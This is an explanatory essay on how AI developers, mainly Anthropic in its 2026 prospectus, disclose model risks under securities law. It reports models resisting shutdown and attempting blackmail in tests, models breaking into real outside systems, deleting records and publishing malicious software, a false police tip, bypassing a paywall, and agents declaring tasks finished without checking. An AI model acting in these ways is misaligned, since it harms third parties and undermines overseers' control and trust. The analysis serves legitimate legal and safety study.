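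The Court held that an honest opinion is not a false statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. The opinion can still mislead if the company leaves out facts about what it knew or how it formed the opinion, and those facts conflict with what a reasonable investor would understand from the statement. For example, if a company says it believes its conduct is lawful, investors would expect it to have consulted a lawyer. But a company does not have to disclose every disagreement. If six senior lawyers approved a practice and one junior lawyer had doubts, leaving out those doubts would not make the opinion misleading.

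Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, estimates a more than 10% chance that AI kills all humans within a decade, which is a useful test case for these rules. The prospectus passages that journalists have quoted say only that AI "could" pose existential risks, without giving a probability.

Suppose Anthropic had written instead, "We believe the risk of a catastrophe is remote." An investor would expect the company's senior experts to broadly agree. Hubinger is not a junior employee, and Amodei, the chief executive, has publicly given a similar or higher figure. Leaving out their views would look like the kind of omission that *Omnicare* forbids.

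"Could" is much harder to attack because it conveys almost nothing about probability. It is consistent with an estimate of 10% or 0.1%. There are also good reasons to leave the number out. State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026) notes that Hubinger called the risk from current models low and was worried about future systems that can improve themselves. It also describes his figure as a considered guess, and other serious researchers put the risk near zero.

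Hubinger also wrote that Anthropic does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people. This remark may matter more legally, because whether a company has a plan is closer to a fact than to an opinion. The prospectus warns that Anthropic's control measures could become less effective as its models improve, which might lead an investor to assume that the company at least has a method for controlling much more capable ones. A shareholder could argue that the lack of a plan was a material fact. Anthropic could answer that no investor would expect it to have solved a problem that the whole field considers open.

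### Three sentences about shutdown

Consider an invented developer that sells AI agents and is about to sell shares to the public. In its laboratory, a model resisted shutdown in 120 of 1,000 tests. In March, a customer's agent ignored a shutdown command for six hours and sent faulty orders to suppliers. The customer cancelled a contract worth 3% of the developer's revenue and is claiming $40 million. The developer could choose between three sentences:

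- **Possible:** "Our models may resist shutdown."
- **Seen in tests:** "In controlled tests, our models have sometimes resisted shutdown, and they may do so when customers use them."
- **Happened in use:** "In March, a customer's agent ignored a shutdown command for six hours. The customer cancelled its contract and is claiming $40 million. Similar events may occur."

The first sentence warns of resistance to shutdown in general. The developer knew of the March event, which was the kind of behaviour it warned about. A lost contract and a large claim would probably matter to an investor. All four answers suggest that the sentence is misleading, so it probably is, at least in the Ninth Circuit.

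The second sentence is more detailed but may be even worse. An investor who learns that the developer has seen resistance in tests will assume it has seen nothing more serious. The sentence therefore fails on the third question more clearly than the first does, because it distinguishes tests from use and implies that the known events happened in tests, when they happened in use.

The third sentence is acceptable if it describes the event fairly, but it would still be misleading if there had been five such events and the developer mentioned only the cheapest. It can also become outdated. If another agent ignored a command before the sale, the developer would have to consider amending its prospectus.

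The results change if the facts do:

| What the developer knows | "May resist" | "Have in tests" | "Happened in March" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No resistance anywhere | Acceptable | False | False |
| Resistance in tests only | Disputed | Acceptable | False |
| Resistance in tests and a costly event in use | Probably misleading | Probably misleading | Acceptable |

The first sentence might not be misleading if the event was immaterial. If the agent in March had stopped after a ten-second delay and no customer had cared, the risk would literally have occurred, but a reasonable investor would probably give it no weight.

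### Whether a test finding means that the risk has come about

The disputed cell in the table matters most for Anthropic. The company warned that its models could attempt blackmail, but one had already done so in a simulation. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer after learning it might be replaced* reports that this happened in 84% of test runs. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic lists ‘existential risks to humanity’ as one of its risk factors* notes that the draft prospectus lists behaviours as possibilities even though researchers had already reported them.

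Shareholders could argue that the warning is about how models behave, and that behavior in tests counts. If a car maker warned that its brakes "may" fail on wet roads when they had failed in 84% of its wet-road tests, few buyers would consider the warning candid. The Alphabet case supports this argument because the Ninth Circuit allowed a claim over a discovered weakness to proceed without proof that anyone had exploited it.

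They could also compare the blackmail passage with the rest of the prospectus. Anthropic states elsewhere that four of its models have entered outside systems and that its models have become better at concealing their behaviour. A reader who sees "have" in some passages and "could" in others may reasonably conclude that the events described with "could" have not happened. Anthropic could respond that in those admissions it disclosed that some of its risks had already materialised, which is what the court in Alphabet found missing.

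Anthropic's best answer is that investors lose money from what models do in use, and that tests exist to find problems before then. The Google+ bug was in a live product that held real people's data, whereas the blackmail test took place in an invented company, so its result doesn't mean that the harm investors were warned about has already happened. Treating it that way would also penalise the developers who test most, since a developer that never tested for blackmail could honestly write "may".

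The age of the finding also helps Anthropic, because a buyer in the November 2026 share sale would care more about current models. The 84% figure comes from a model released eighteen months earlier, in May 2025, and Anthropic has since reported much better results on the original blackmail tests.

Whether "may" is misleading depends largely on whether the warning describes a tendency or an event. One clear test can establish the tendency described in "Our models may attempt blackmail", but no simulation can bring about the harm described in "Blackmail by our models may harm customers". The reported wording of Anthropic's warning is closer to describing a tendency, since it concerns behaviour that models could exhibit. But it appears in a section about threats to the business, next to lawsuits and lost reputation, so a judge might well read it as a warning about an event.

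Stating that the behaviour has *not* occurred would be much riskier than either, and a court would look closely at any sentence in the prospectus that reassured investors about current models.

### Whether published system cards had already informed the market

Even if the test finding counts, Anthropic can use the truth-on-the-market defence, which holds that a company can't mislead investors about something they already know. Anthropic admitted in its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 that every version it tested could "be made to act inappropriately in service of goals related to self-preservation", as Quartz reported at the time. The blackmail test also came up in a national television interview later that year, covered in CBS News' *Why Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei spends so much time warning*.

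Facebook tried the same defence and failed. It pointed to articles about Cambridge Analytica that had appeared before its annual report. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that most of them mentioned the data collection only in passing, and that in some, Facebook or Cambridge Analytica had denied important facts. A company that uses this defence has a "heavy burden" to show that the truth reached the public with enough "intensity and credibility" to cancel out the misleading impression.

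Anthropic is in a stronger position because it published the finding itself. In the same ruling, the judge discussed *Sneed v. Talphera* (2025), in which the Ninth Circuit doubted that a company had meant to defraud investors by concealing information it was disclosing in many other places. The judge said Facebook's case was different because journalists, not Facebook, had revealed the misuse. By that reasoning, a shareholder would struggle to show that Anthropic used its prospectus to hide a result it had publicised for more than a year.

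This helps less under Section 11, where intent is irrelevant. Anthropic would have to argue instead that the omission was immaterial because the information was already available. Shareholders could respond that Anthropic's shares had no public market price before the sale that could have reflected the system cards. Section 11 also exists so that buyers can rely on the registration statement without reading hundreds of pages of technical reports on the company's website.

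Some evidence suggests that the blackmail finding didn't matter much to the people who knew about it. CBS News reported that Anthropic's disclosures didn't seem to have hurt its finances, and that 300,000 businesses were using its models. If customers read about the test and kept buying, an investor might reasonably have given it little weight. This evidence is weaker for tests of newer, more autonomous models, which can do more damage.

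A fraud claim over the blackmail sentence looks weak. A Section 11 claim could not be dismissed for lack of intent, but it would face a serious dispute about materiality. The defence covers only what Anthropic has published. If Anthropic had an unpublished test result about a model that customers were already using, the old system cards would do little to justify the word "could".

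## How incidents outside the laboratory are reported to investors

Before Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026, it had disclosed at least seven incidents involving its models, all first on its own website. The prospectus covers at least five: a hacking group's misuse of Claude Code in 2025, and four cases in which models broke into other organisations' systems. No securities rule required Anthropic to report any of them when they happened, because it had not yet sold shares to the public. The newer laws for AI developers mostly apply to much more serious harm.

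### From the event to the prospectus

| Incident | Happened | Anthropic found it | Became public | Harm | In the prospectus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-sponsored hackers misuse Claude Code | 2025 | September 2025 | November 2025 | A few successful intrusions among about 30 targets | Yes |
| Three models break into three organisations | From April 2026 | 24 July 2026 | 30 July 2026 | Stolen credentials and data, deleted records, malicious software on 15 systems | Yes |
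| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into outside systems | January 2026 | August 2026 | September 2026 | Changed settings, access to personal data | Yes |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 sends police a false tip | 18 July 2026 | 28 September 2026 | 9 October 2026 | A false entry in a police website's records | Unclear |
| Claude gets paid vote data from Georgia without paying | By October 2026 | By October 2026 | 9 October 2026; state named on 25 October | An unpaid fee | Unclear |

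Anthropic took longer to notice most of these incidents than to disclose them. It found the first three break-ins at least 12 weeks after the earliest one occurred and disclosed them six days later, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The fourth went unnoticed for at least six months. Anthropic said in September that its first search, of about 141,000 test transcripts, had relied on an AI agent and missed some of them. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

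When Anthropic submitted its confidential draft prospectus on 1 June, at least two of the four break-ins had already happened, but the company did not yet know about them. If it had sold shares that month, buyers would have received a prospectus that didn't mention them. Not knowing about the break-ins would not have protected Anthropic from a claim under Section 11.

### The 2025 hacking campaign

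In September 2025, Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group that was manipulating Claude Code, its programming agent, into attacking about 30 targets around the world. NDTV Profit reports that Anthropic cited the case in its prospectus and said a limited number of the intrusions had succeeded.

Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's work on such threats, told CyberScoop that the company doesn't rely only on its models to refuse harmful requests, because users can trick any model into ignoring its safety training. Automated classifiers flagged suspicious activity, and investigators then used Claude to examine it. They looked at many prompts together, since a single request to scan a system for weaknesses could come from a criminal or from the owner's security team.

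This is misuse, because people chose the targets and wanted the attacks to succeed. The date and the number of targets make the passage far more informative than a warning that criminals "may" misuse Claude. But "a limited number" of intrusions could mean two or eight. The reported wording also omits what the attackers took and what the case cost Anthropic.

### Four break-ins that began as tests

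All four break-ins happened in capture-the-flag exercises built by an outside company, Irregular. In these exercises, a model has to break into a machine and find a hidden piece of information, the flag. The model was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the internet open. The instructions did not limit where it could look for the flag.

The fictional target in Claude Opus 4.7's exercise shared its name with a real company. In four runs, the model attacked the real company, took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic considered this the most serious harm it had found in July. In September it said the model had also deleted records, which the July post had not mentioned.

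Claude Mythos 5 found instructions in its exercise to install a program that didn't exist. It wrote a malicious program with the same name and uploaded it to PyPI, the public collection from which most programmers install Python software. The malicious program was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure.

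An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it identified the company as real. When Anthropic later re-ran the model from points in the same transcript, the model usually continued the attack, so the original outcome may have been lucky.

Anthropic probably described the January case in more detail than any other in its prospectus. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*, an early version of a model kept working on an impossible task, found a stored password and used it to gain administrator access to an outside system. It then collected more credentials, changed settings and accessed an individual's personal data.

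#### A changed explanation

In July, Anthropic called the break-ins "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software that runs a model in a test. The models had written that they were in a simulation, and Anthropic took this as evidence that they believed it.

Anthropic revised this view in September, concluding that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing the task and had acted recklessly. In one experiment, researchers re-ran Mythos 5 from points in its transcript but made it clearer that the environment was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often, but its actions barely changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

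The two explanations have different consequences for an investor because a company can correct a network setting in a day, while a model's tendency to ignore inconvenient evidence may affect every customer who uses it. Anthropic replies that the behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to carry out a cyberattack. It also found that the safeguards in Claude Code's automatic mode would have blocked two of the three break-ins it studied in depth, and that the cybersecurity classifiers on its public model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three.

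These safeguards are good reasons to expect fewer incidents, but not zero. When Anthropic recreated parts of the incidents in a simulation, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, were willing to do so about 30% of the time.

#### What investors read about the break-ins

The break-ins appear on page 48 of the prospectus, according to Diario Popular's *Anthropic advirtió el peligro de su IA, el cual accedió a sistemas*. Anthropic disclosed the number of models, the length of the sessions (10 to 34 hours of active work) and the configuration error. It also said it had notified the affected parties and had found no evidence that the models coordinated or tried to evade oversight.

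Anthropic had published three of the incidents in July and the fourth in September, although NDTV called them "previously undisclosed". According to Anthropic, the models used a connection that somebody had left open by mistake, whereas NDTV wrote that they "escaped" their test environments. The difference matters because a model that can break out of a sealed environment is harder to contain.

NDTV's report doesn't mention the September findings of biased reasoning and recklessness. If the prospectus also omits them, investors received only the more reassuring part of the explanation. However, CBS News reports that Anthropic used the term "misaligned behavior" when it warned about models entering other people's systems, so the company did not attribute the risk to faulty configuration alone.

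METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, agreed to investigate the break-ins for an initial eight weeks, with the option to extend. Anthropic agreed to give METR wide access to transcripts and to let employees share confidential information with it.

Anthropic also told investors that it had responded by suspending some cybersecurity evaluations and pausing the riskier environments it uses for reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards. It had separately delayed the first stage of training for a new model by more than a month to improve protection against theft of the model. That delay, which Diario Popular places on page 52, is therefore not evidence that the break-ins stopped the project. Anthropic warned that such pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors.

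Diario Popular also reports admissions that models from Anthropic and others in the industry have bypassed network restrictions, given themselves permissions without authorisation and declared tasks finished without checking the results. According to the newspaper, Anthropic said that attempts to resist shutdown and conduct resembling blackmail "se observaron" (were observed). This suggests that Anthropic disclosed these behaviours as having already happened, although a Spanish paraphrase is weaker evidence than the English quotations, which use "could". The paraphrase also leaves unclear whether the behaviours happened outside tests.

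### The false police tip and the Georgia data

On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. It falsely wrote that it might have information about a case and that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page. *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (Anderson, 2026) reports that Anthropic had asked the model to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages.

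Anthropic had forbidden the model to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, make purchases or submit anything destructive. It had not forbidden submitting forms, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. A person would probably have understood that inventing evidence in a murder case was unacceptable, even without a rule against submitting forms.

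The website marked the tip as spam, so it never reached investigators. Anthropic described the real-world impact of this and similar incidents as "minimal". That seems fair for this tip, but the spam filter prevented the harm, not Anthropic. A more convincing tip might have sent detectives after the wrong person.

Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia* reports that Anthropic discovered the false tip on 28 September, 72 days after its model sent it, and told the Philadelphia police on 7 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic ended the testing process and added another check for future tests.

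Anthropic published the case on 9 October in a report that also described Claude getting around restrictions on paid data. Reuters' *Anthropic’s Claude accessed Georgia state vote count data behind paywall* says the company confirmed on 25 October, the day before the public filing, that one such case involved vote counts from the US state of Georgia. Claude had not touched the voter registration system or changed any records.

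The Georgia incident may matter more to investors than the small unpaid fee suggests. The break-ins and the false tip began in tests, but the Georgia incident happened while an Anthropic team was using Claude for a statistics project. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude AI Bypassed Georgia Vote Data Paywall Without Human Authorisation*, nobody had told Claude to request the token, a digital key, that opened the paid data. Many businesses use agents to collect public data, so AI companies' customers could easily encounter the same behaviour.

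NDTV, NDTV Profit and CBS News don't mention the false tip in their accounts of the prospectus, and NDTV reports the Georgia case separately from the filing. This is only weak evidence that Anthropic left the two incidents out of the prospectus, since each article covers a few of the 93 pages of risk factors. If it did, the omission may well be lawful, because the requirement is to include material facts and neither incident seems to have cost much money on its own. Anthropic would find it harder to defend a statement that its models had acted without permission only in cybersecurity tests.

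### OpenAI and Hugging Face

The public did not learn of OpenAI's best-known incident from a prospectus. In July 2026, a large group of the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, while looking for answers to a test. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* reports that the agents had escaped an isolated environment by exploiting previously unknown software flaws.

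Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, before anyone outside had connected it with OpenAI. OpenAI said on 21 July that its agents were responsible and published a technical report in August. METR investigated separately and reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to examine its own tests. In doing so, Anthropic discovered incidents of its own, which neither company's investors could have learned about from a securities filing at the time.

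In July, OpenAI and Anthropic each described incidents in a post on their own websites and chose what to publish. In October, Anthropic described its incidents again in a prospectus, which made it liable to shareholders for errors and omissions in that document. OpenAI had no public prospectus, though the general ban on securities fraud also covers private share sales.

OpenAI's technical report and METR's investigation explain step by step how the agents behaved, so they are probably more useful to an engineer than a page in a prospectus. A prospectus is more useful for the business consequences, and it should cover lawsuits. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, a non-profit group, has already sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI calls the lawsuit "completely without merit". If OpenAI goes public while the case is pending, it will have to consider whether investors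 need to know about the lawsuit.

### Who has to be told, and how quickly

| Channel | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form 8-K, Item 1.05 | A material cybersecurity incident affecting the company's own systems | Four business days after the company decides that it is material | SEC and the public |
| Form 10-Q | The end of a quarter; includes material changes to the risk factors | 40 or 45 days after the quarter ends | SEC and the public |
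| Form 10-K | The end of the financial year; includes full risk factors | 60 to 90 days after the year ends | SEC and the public |
| California's SB 53 | A critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | State Office of Emergency Services, or an authority such as the police if the danger is imminent |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A safety incident, defined much as in California | 72 hours after the developer determines that one has occurred | State office within the Department of Financial Services |
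| EU code of practice | A serious incident involving a developer's model | 2 to 15 days after the developer learns of its model's involvement | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

#### Form 8-K

A listed US company uses Form 8-K to announce important events between its regular reports. Item 1.05, which the SEC added in 2023, covers cybersecurity incidents. The company must decide without unreasonable delay whether an incident is material. If it is, the company normally has four business days from that decision to describe what happened and the likely effect on the business. The US Attorney General can allow more time if publication would endanger national security or public safety.

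The 8-K item covers unauthorised events that endanger the filing company's own systems or the information in them. When Claude broke into another company's database, that company might therefore have had to file an 8-K if it was listed, but the model's developer would not.

A victim can only report an intrusion it knows about. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach in July had not noticed the intrusions. Anthropic contacted the organisations on 27 July, three days after it identified the incidents. If a developer waits a month to tell a victim, the victim's shareholders may also go uninformed for that month.

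Item 1.05 could still apply to an AI developer if thieves copied one of its models, or if its own agents damaged its code without authorisation. The event doesn't have to be malicious. A developer can also voluntarily announce any other incident on Form 8-K, under an item for events it considers important to shareholders.

#### Quarterly and annual reports

No general rule makes a listed US company publish every material event immediately. The company can leave many incidents that fall outside Item 1.05 until its next quarterly report, in which it has to update its risk factors and describe important new lawsuits. Suppose a newly listed developer files its first-quarter report on 15 May and discovers a costly intrusion by one of its agents the next day. Its next quarterly report is due on 14 August, so investors could wait three months to learn of the intrusion. But the developer could not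 sell new shares in the meantime with a document that hid it.

Anthropic's first annual report will be due by 31 March 2027 if its financial year ends in December. The company will then have to decide whether the risk factors should include incidents since the share sale and any new findings from METR.

#### California and New York

SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a critical safety incident narrowly. The definition covers theft of a model, or loss of control over it, that causes death or injury. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law sets at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Finally, it covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

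The part on deception excludes behaviour in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". A developer therefore doesn't have to report an incident when a safety test succeeds in getting a model to hide its actions.

The exclusion is narrow. Irregular designed its exercises to elicit hacking, not deception of Anthropic, so the exclusion might not have applied if a model had deceived Anthropic during one of them to get around the company's monitoring. Anthropic found no attempt to evade oversight, and nobody is known to have been injured, so the four break-ins probably did not meet California's definition. The false police tip and the Georgia data clearly did not meet it.

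New York revised its RAISE Act in 2026 to follow California's law more closely. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, but the two laws define incidents similarly, so the shorter deadline won't reveal many smaller incidents.

Shareholders won't normally see reports made under either law. California exempts the reports from its public-records law and plans to publish only anonymised yearly summaries. The reports could still matter in a shareholder lawsuit, because a developer that has told a state about an incident would struggle to claim later that it didn't know about it.

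#### The European code

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI fits the break-ins better. The code is voluntary, but Anthropic and OpenAI have signed it. The EU's AI Act separately requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents without undue delay. The code gives developers two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm to health, property or fundamental rights.

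Anthropic identified the first three break-ins on 24 July, so a five-day reporting deadline would have ended on 29 July, one day before its public post. Whether the deadline applied depends on how serious the breaches were and how the rules treat tests of models not yet on the European market. The case for reporting is stronger for Opus 4.7's deletion of a real company's records than for a false entry in a spam folder.

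### What a small breach could cost

A small breach may cost an AI developer little directly but still put a large amount of revenue at risk. Anthropic, for example, had revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and an adjusted operating margin of 11%, according to thezvi. At that rate, its annual revenue would be about $67 billion and its adjusted operating profit about $7.4 billion.

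Suppose one of its agents breaks into a small company. All the assumptions in the table are invented.

| Consequence | Assumption | Cost | Share of yearly operating profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct cost | Investigation, repairs and compensation | $5 million | 0.07% |
| Customers leave | Anthropic loses 1% of its revenue for a year | $672 million | 9% |
| A release is delayed | A model that would add 10% to revenue arrives a month late | $560 million | 8% |

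The lost customers would cost about 134 times as much as the breach itself. In the table, Anthropic's expenses are assumed to stay the same when revenue falls, so each dollar of lost revenue is also a dollar of lost profit. This assumption is too pessimistic, because fewer customers need less computing power, but it isn't absurd. NDTV Profit notes that Anthropic's revenue depends largely on how much customers use its models, while many of its infrastructure costs are fixed.

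An investor also has to consider how likely the customers are to leave and the release is to slip. With a 2% chance of losing the customers and a 5% chance of the delay, the expected cost, including the direct cost, is about $46 million, or 0.6% of yearly profit, which would probably not be material. If both chances rose to 30%, the expected cost would be about $375 million, or 5% of profit. Accountants often use 5% as a rough first threshold for judging whether an error in a company's accounts is material, although SEC staff have warned against relying on it alone.

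Third-quarter results are some evidence that the real chances are low. Anthropic disclosed all four break-ins that quarter, and its revenue still grew 45% from the previous quarter. thezvi considers that growth disappointing but attributes the shortfall mainly to stronger competing models. The evidence is limited because nobody knows how fast revenue would have grown without the break-ins, and large customers may be unable to leave until their contracts end.

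Delays look more plausible than a loss of customers, since Anthropic paused some training environments and evaluations after the break-ins. A longer pause could make an incident material even if it cost little to fix. A series of incidents could also be material, even if each cost only $5 million to fix, because a customer who ignores one false police tip may reconsider after the fifth unauthorised intrusion.

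A developer whose model broke into another company's systems might reasonably conclude that it had nothing to report, even if the breach was material to the victim. A $5 million loss, for example, would equal a quarter of the yearly revenue of a company with $20 million in sales. If that company were listed in the United States, it would very likely have to file an 8-K within four business days of deciding that the breach was material.

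## How regulators and courts use the wording

SEC staff had more than five months to review Anthropic's prospectus before the company could sell shares. They checked whether the document told investors enough, but did not assess whether Claude was safe. Other authorities can ask about safety, and they can quote the filing when they do, as can anyone who sues the company. The day after the filing became public, a US senator quoted it in a letter to Anthropic.

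### How SEC staff review a prospectus

Anthropic first submitted a confidential draft registration statement. Congress created this option in 2012, mainly for smaller companies, and the SEC extended it to first-time issuers of any size in 2017, as Mondaq's *SEC Expands Eligibility For Confidential Draft Registration Statement Submissions* explains.

SEC staff usually send their first comment letter about four weeks after they receive a draft. They may ask the company to explain a figure, support a claim or add a missing fact. The company replies by letter and submits an amended draft, and this repeats until the staff have no more comments. The company then asks the SEC to declare the registration statement effective, and it can't complete any sales until the SEC does so. Anthropic set its price at $83 a share on 18 November and began trading the next day, according to Moran, so its registration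 statement must have taken effect by then.

When the SEC declares a registration statement effective, it is not approving the shares. Every prospectus must state that the SEC has neither approved nor disapproved them, and a company that tells buyers otherwise breaks the law. The SEC can stop an offering because the registration statement is false or incomplete, but not because the product is dangerous. A company can therefore sell shares in a very dangerous business if it describes the danger fully and accurately.

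Some US states used to go further and block share sales they considered too risky. In 1980, Massachusetts kept its residents from buying into Apple's first share sale for this reason. Its regulators were judging the price of the shares and did not assess the safety of the computers. In 1996, Congress ended the states' power to block sales of shares listed on the main national exchanges, including Nasdaq, where Anthropic trades.

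SEC chairman Paul Atkins called Anthropic's existential warning "an unusual type of disclosure" that he hadn't seen before, according to Asianet Newsable's *SEC Chair Paul Atkins Says SEC Staff Is Reviewing Anthropic’s ‘Unusual’ AI*. He was speaking on CNBC on 29 September, while the review was under way, and added that the staff ask questions to draw out the disclosure investors need. For example, staff often ask whether something a company describes as a possibility has already happened, and they can ask this about resistance to shutdown without knowing how to test a model.

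### What the drafts show

Anthropic had produced seven versions of its prospectus by 26 October: the first draft, five confidential amendments and the public filing. All are now on the SEC's website. In National Law Review's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7*, a lawyer who takes companies public compared them and found that Anthropic had toned down its sales claims. It deleted a boast about "the fastest enterprise adoption of any technology in history". It also added caveats to its run-rate revenue, a yearly figure projected from recent sales, and calculated revenue per employee from past results instead.

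The lawyer infers that SEC staff asked for these edits, because he has seen the same comments on other growth companies' figures for a decade. He is probably right about the figures. But companies also change their drafts because the business has changed or managers prefer different wording, according to another analysis in the National Law Review. The drafts show, for example, that Anthropic's founders gained a special share with 50.1% of the votes during the review. The lawyer treats this as a decision about control rather than a response to the SEC.

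Neither comparison mentions a change to the warnings about model behaviour. Anthropic kept the phrases on shutdown, concealment and blackmail that Wang and Soni had quoted from the September draft, whatever SEC staff asked in the last month of the review.

Anthropic must have written the passage on the models' break-ins after the first draft, because it discovered the break-ins only later. The company had reason to add the passage even if nobody at the SEC asked. Unchanged wording doesn't show that SEC staff had no questions, either. They may have asked whether a model had already attempted blackmail and accepted an explanation that Anthropic never added to the prospectus.

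The comment letters would settle much of this. The SEC publishes them, with the company's replies, no earlier than 20 business days after a registration statement takes effect. If Anthropic's took effect on 18 November, the earliest possible date is 17 December, so the letters were not yet public in late November. The published replies may also be incomplete, because a company can ask the SEC to keep sensitive information, such as unpublished test results, confidential.

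### The SEC's policy on AI disclosure

The SEC has no disclosure rule specific to AI. In December 2025, its Investor Advisory Committee recommended guidance that would ask companies to define what they mean by "artificial intelligence", describe how their boards oversee its use, and report any material effects it has on their operations and customers.

Atkins resisted new disclosure requirements for AI, arguing that existing rules already require companies to disclose its material effects and that the SEC shouldn't write new rules for every new development in business.

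Anthropic wrote its long risk section under the existing rules, which gives him some support. But SpaceX, writing under the same rules, didn't mention models that resist their operators, which is evidence for the other side.

The committee's proposal would probably not have closed this gap, because it mainly concerned companies that use AI. Under it, investors might have learned more about how Anthropic's directors oversee its models, but not how often those models resist shutdown. A more useful rule would require developers to state, for each behaviour they warn about, whether they have observed it in tests, in ordinary use or not at all. Atkins's own reform of Regulation S-K aims mostly to shorten risk sections, and its changes to risk factors had still not been proposed in late November.

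### AI washing and overstated safety

The SEC has been more active against "AI washing", the practice of exaggerating what a company's AI does:

| Case | What the company or founder claimed | What the SEC said was true |
|---|---|---|
| Delphia and Global Predictions, 2024 | They used AI in their investment services in particular ways | They did not have the AI capabilities they described |
| Presto Automation, 2025 | Its voice system removed the need for people to take drive-through orders | People had to help with most orders |
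| Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, 2025 | AI completed customers' purchases | Contract workers completed them by hand |

Delphia and Global Predictions paid $400,000 between them. Presto settled without a fine, partly because of its poor finances. The SEC sued Saniger, who had raised more than $42 million from investors.

All these cases concern overstated capability, but Rule 10b-5 also applies to statements about safety. The closest precedents come from other industries. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in 2018, Boeing publicly called the aircraft "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies". According to the SEC, the company already knew that part of the flight-control system posed a safety problem. In 2022, Boeing agreed to pay $200 million to settle the charges. A year later, the mining company Vale agreed to pay $55.9 million to settle charges that it had misled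 investors about the safety of its dams, one of which had collapsed and killed 270 people.

An AI developer would take a similar risk if it told investors that its models reliably obey shutdown commands when its own tests showed otherwise. It is harder to prove that a company understated a danger, because an investigator can count the orders that people handled for Presto but can't check an estimate of catastrophic risk in the same way. thezvi's criticism that Anthropic plays down the danger is mostly about tone and emphasis, while a court would usually want a specific statement that conflicted with what the company knew.

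A company might also exaggerate the danger. The State of AI argues that talk of existential risk has long had little downside for Anthropic and has helped set it apart from competitors. A warning that AI may become powerful enough to threaten humanity also implies to investors that the technology is powerful. Inventing such a danger to make models sound more capable would be a form of AI washing. Such a case would be difficult to bring, because the investor would have to claim that a warning of catastrophe made the shares look more attractive.

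### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* reports that the inquiry began in the summer. A source quoted in CNA's *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI, source says* said it was already under way when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July.

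The FTC plans to demand information from the developers and METR, and to make executives testify. METR has investigated incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, so it may hold evidence that neither company has published.

The inquiry concerns possible "unfair or deceptive acts", according to The Pulse of NH's *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). The two words refer to different legal tests, and a prospectus could be useful for both:

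- **Deception:** The FTC can compare what a company tells investors with what it tells customers. Suppose a developer advertises an agent as safe to leave unattended but warns in its prospectus that the agent may break into other people's systems. Few customers read prospectuses, so the warning would not correct the advertisement.
- **Unfairness:** The FTC has to show that a practice causes, or is likely to cause, substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh. A prospectus can show that the developer foresaw the harm, but not how likely it is.

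The FTC may not press the AI laboratories very hard. An official said the agency was not telling them to stop and did not want the inquiry to hold back the United States in the race for superintelligence (ChannelNews, *La FTC ouvre une enquête sur OpenAI, Anthropic et les laboratoires d'IA*). As of 1 October, the agency had not said whether it had found any violations (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*).

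### State attorneys general

States can sue a developer for overstating safety even if the developer has never published a prospectus. In June 2026, Florida's Attorney General sued OpenAI under the state's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act and other laws, alleging that the company had misrepresented the safety of ChatGPT and harmed children. Because OpenAI has no public risk factors, the state has to rely on the company's other statements.

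In September, Florida asked the judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. That request was still pending in mid-November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. OpenAI replied that it had already paused training its most capable models and would work with states on policies for "the entire AI industry – not just one company". Eight more states sued OpenAI in October, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users to harm themselves or others.

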